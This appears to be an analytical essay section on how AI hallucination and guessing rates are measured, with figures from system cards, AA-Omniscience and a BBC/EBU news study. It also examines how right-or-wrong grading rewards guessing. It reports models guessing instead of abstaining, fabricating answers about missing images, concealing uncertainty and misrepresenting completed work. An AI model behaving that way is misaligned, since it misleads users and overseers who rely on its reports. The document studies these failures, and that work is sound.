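In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are shares of the questions a model does not get right, so they are higher than the share of all questions it gets wrong. If a model is right on a share a of all questions and its guessing rate on the rest is g, it is wrong on a share (1 − a)·g. For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 0.4 × 0.59, or about 24%, of all questions.

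Someone reading an answer may care about a third measure, the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The same model attempts 84% of questions and answers 24% of all questions wrongly, so about 29% of its attempted answers are wrong. The next table shows all three measures. It assumes an accuracy of 60% for every model to isolate the effect of guessing, although their real accuracies differ.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted |
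|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The guessing rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Its guessing rate is 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it still makes 20 errors but abstains only 10 times. Its guessing rate doubles to 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, although the model is more useful.

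For this reason, the guessing rate is best read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. On 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% scores about 36, while a model with only 50% accuracy but a guessing rate of 4% scores 48.

The guessing rate can also be calculated for other tests that report errors and abstentions separately. On SimpleQA, it was 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If its other answers were all correct, its guessing rate was about 18%.

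These figures don't measure how often chatbots make errors in ordinary use. The questions are harder than most questions people ask, and many chatbots can search the web. AA-Omniscience also treats every reply as either an attempt or a refusal, so a model gets no credit for adding "but I'm not sure" to a wrong answer.

### Error rates on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It found that the model's hallucination rate with web browsing enabled was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. It judged the model to be on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

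OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The comparison used the highest reasoning setting and a search tool.

Differences in settings, such as whether the model can browse the web, may explain why reports on the same release give different error rates. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which relays Mashable's report on OpenAI's figures, gives error rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and lower rates with browsing. The 5.8% in Aigazine's report is probably the rate with browsing. If so, web access cut GPT-5.2's major errors by almost half.

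In 2026, OpenAI's published factuality tests moved towards harder prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three test sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI warns that the results don't reflect how common errors are in production.

| Model tested | Compared with | Prompts | Change in factual errors |
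|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | About 60% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Over 60% fewer on high-stakes prompts, about 30% fewer on the others |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer |

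The first result is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the next two from *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update OpenAI published in August, and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In that card, OpenAI says error rates on flagged conversations are "expected to be much higher than the true error rates in production". The only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, also uses flagged conversations.

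Testing a new model on prompts where users flagged an older model's errors can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of all prompts, and the new model is wrong on 40% of the prompts that the old one gets wrong. On the flagged prompts, the new model will seem to have eliminated 60% of the errors, although both models have the same overall error rate.

The real bias is probably smaller, because the old model may sometimes get a flagged question right when it is run again, and because the flags come from several earlier models. This bias can't fully explain the improvement in the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, since errors also fell by about 60% on the two sets that weren't built from flagged conversations. The size of the improvement also depends on which older model OpenAI chose for comparison. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations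 by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

The method that comes closest to measuring how likely ChatGPT is to hallucinate for its own users is what OpenAI now calls deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the last reply in recent conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled the conversations uniformly and used a judge model to label problems such as fabricated facts. The sample excluded conversations with images or audio and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data.

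OpenAI describes the resulting rate of fabricated facts as "very low", but adds that the judge is less precise for this category. When errors are rare and the judge is imprecise, false alarms can outnumber real errors. To check the simulation, the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic and compared the results with what that model had done. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7.

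OpenAI also tested each category of bad behaviour for a change at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of tests. With ten independent categories and no real change in any, the chance of at least one apparent change could be as high as 65%. The two significant changes for GPT-5.6 Sol were a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in misrepresenting completed work.

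### Answers about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. It found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, the category closest to hallucination, affected 20%. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) uses the 45% figure in its title, which describes every answer with a significant problem as erroneous.

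Bersin mentions that assistants gave wrong answers to "who is the Pope" and "who is the Chancellor of Germany". A new pope and a new chancellor took office in May 2025, so these errors probably came from outdated knowledge. Answers to news questions are unusually likely to have changed after a model was trained.

Even 20% is far above the rate of less than 1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 on current events. Part of the gap is probably due to counting wrong claims instead of answers with errors. OpenAI's figure seems to be a share of claims, since the share of responses with errors was much higher across all topics. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 10% of answers contain an error.

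The two studies also differed in their questions, graders and models. Journalists judged the answers in the EBU study, while a language model judged OpenAI's. The broadcasters tested four products as they were in mid-2025, and OpenAI tested a later model with browsing turned on. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap without testing the same models on the same questions with the same graders.

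### Whether grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after their initial training because most tests reward it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore earns a higher average score whenever q is above zero, even for a randomly guessed birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

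Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducts w points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q − (1 − q)·w on average, which is positive only if q is above w/(1 + w). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer when its answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a three-point penalty, more than 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding penalties like these to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions.

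If a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 20 questions and answers them all, it will get 12 right and 8 wrong on average. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, it scores 12. A one-point penalty for each wrong answer lowers its score to 4, and a three-point penalty lowers it to −12. If abstaining scores zero, the model should abstain only under the three-point penalty. Abstaining would then prevent 8 wrong answers but also lose 12 right ones.

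The SimpleQA results show that ranking models by accuracy can reward guessing, since it puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini even though o4-mini gives many more wrong answers. NewsGuard's fail rate creates a similar incentive, because a chatbot that declines to answer scores no better than one that repeats a false claim.

It is harder to show that this incentive causes models to guess, but OpenAI's test with missing images offers some indirect evidence. When the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered questions about images it had never received 88.8% of the time, compared with 54% under looser requirements. OpenAI concluded that the model had put following instructions ahead of abstaining. So a model can guess more when the required format leaves no room for "I don't know", although GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34%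 of the time under both sets of requirements. The evidence is indirect because the test varied the instructions in the prompt, while a grading scheme affects a model through training.

Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59%. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which right-or-wrong benchmarks determine how much models guess, because developers competing on the same benchmarks should then produce models with similar rates. But public benchmarks are only one influence. Developers choose their own training rewards, and one who wants a high score on the AA-Omniscience index has a reason to teach a model to abstain. The clearest evidence would come from training copies of one model that differ only in whether wrong answers lose points.

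Changing the grading wouldn't prevent every error. If a model is 99% sure of something false, it will answer even if a wrong answer loses 50 points. Guo and Li's result on limited memory suggests that such errors may be common for arbitrary facts, because the scheme that uses the least memory gives some false claims the same confidence as true ones.

### Comparing the rates with the theorems

The existence results can't explain why one model makes more errors than another. Every computable model fails on the ground truth in Theorem 8 of Suzuki and colleagues, so the theorem applies equally to GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It also applies equally to GPT-5.2 with and without browsing, at least if the model searches a fixed collection of pages. No measured error rate could be evidence against the theorem, since a model that answers every question in a finite sample correctly may still fail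 on infinitely many others.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives an error rate, but only for a worst-case ground truth and distribution, so it is consistent with the much lower rates on representative ChatGPT prompts. Those lower rates are evidence that people's questions are far from the worst case, presumably because many are common and many others follow patterns that a model can learn.

Newer models have often made fewer errors than older ones, but this doesn't test Suzuki and colleagues' positive theorem, because developers change the training method, the reasoning effort and the search tools as well as the data. Newer models also sometimes make more errors. In Aigazine's reading, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong and the later GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% wrong. Testing the theorem would require training the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and measuring its errors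 each time on new queries from the same distribution.

The share of questions that a model answers wrongly is (1 − a)·g, where 1 − a is the share it can't answer correctly and g is the share of those on which it guesses. The results on missing data and limited memory concern 1 − a. Training and grading strongly affect g. If two models had the same accuracy but guessing rates of 59% and 4%, the first would give almost 15 times as many wrong answers.

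A singleton rate could in principle predict a minimum error rate for a base model. To test the prediction, a developer would have to measure the singleton rate for a class of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. This is harder than counting sentences, because the same birthday can appear in many wordings and languages. The developer would also need the number of plausible wrong answers, the calibration shortfall δ and the base model's error rate on prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training data. System cards report errors by finished chatbots on users' prompts, so their figures can't be used to test the prediction.

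Those measurements would make the bound testable. In the earlier birthday example with 100 million training examples, a δ of 2% would put the lower bound on the error rate at about 16%. If the base model were wrong only 5% of the time, at least one of the bound's assumptions would have to be false. Perhaps the birthdays weren't arbitrary, because other text in the training data contained clues to them.

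A finished chatbot can abstain or look up the answer, but the singleton rate may still help predict which questions it can't answer from memory. To test this, researchers could group questions by how often the answer appears in the training data, turn off web search, and record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group. If rare facts are the problem, accuracy should be lowest for answers that appear once or never. The split between errors and abstentions in those groups would show how much later training had taught the model to abstain instead of guessing. Outside researchers can run this test on models whose developers publish the training data, but for most commercial chatbots only the developer can.
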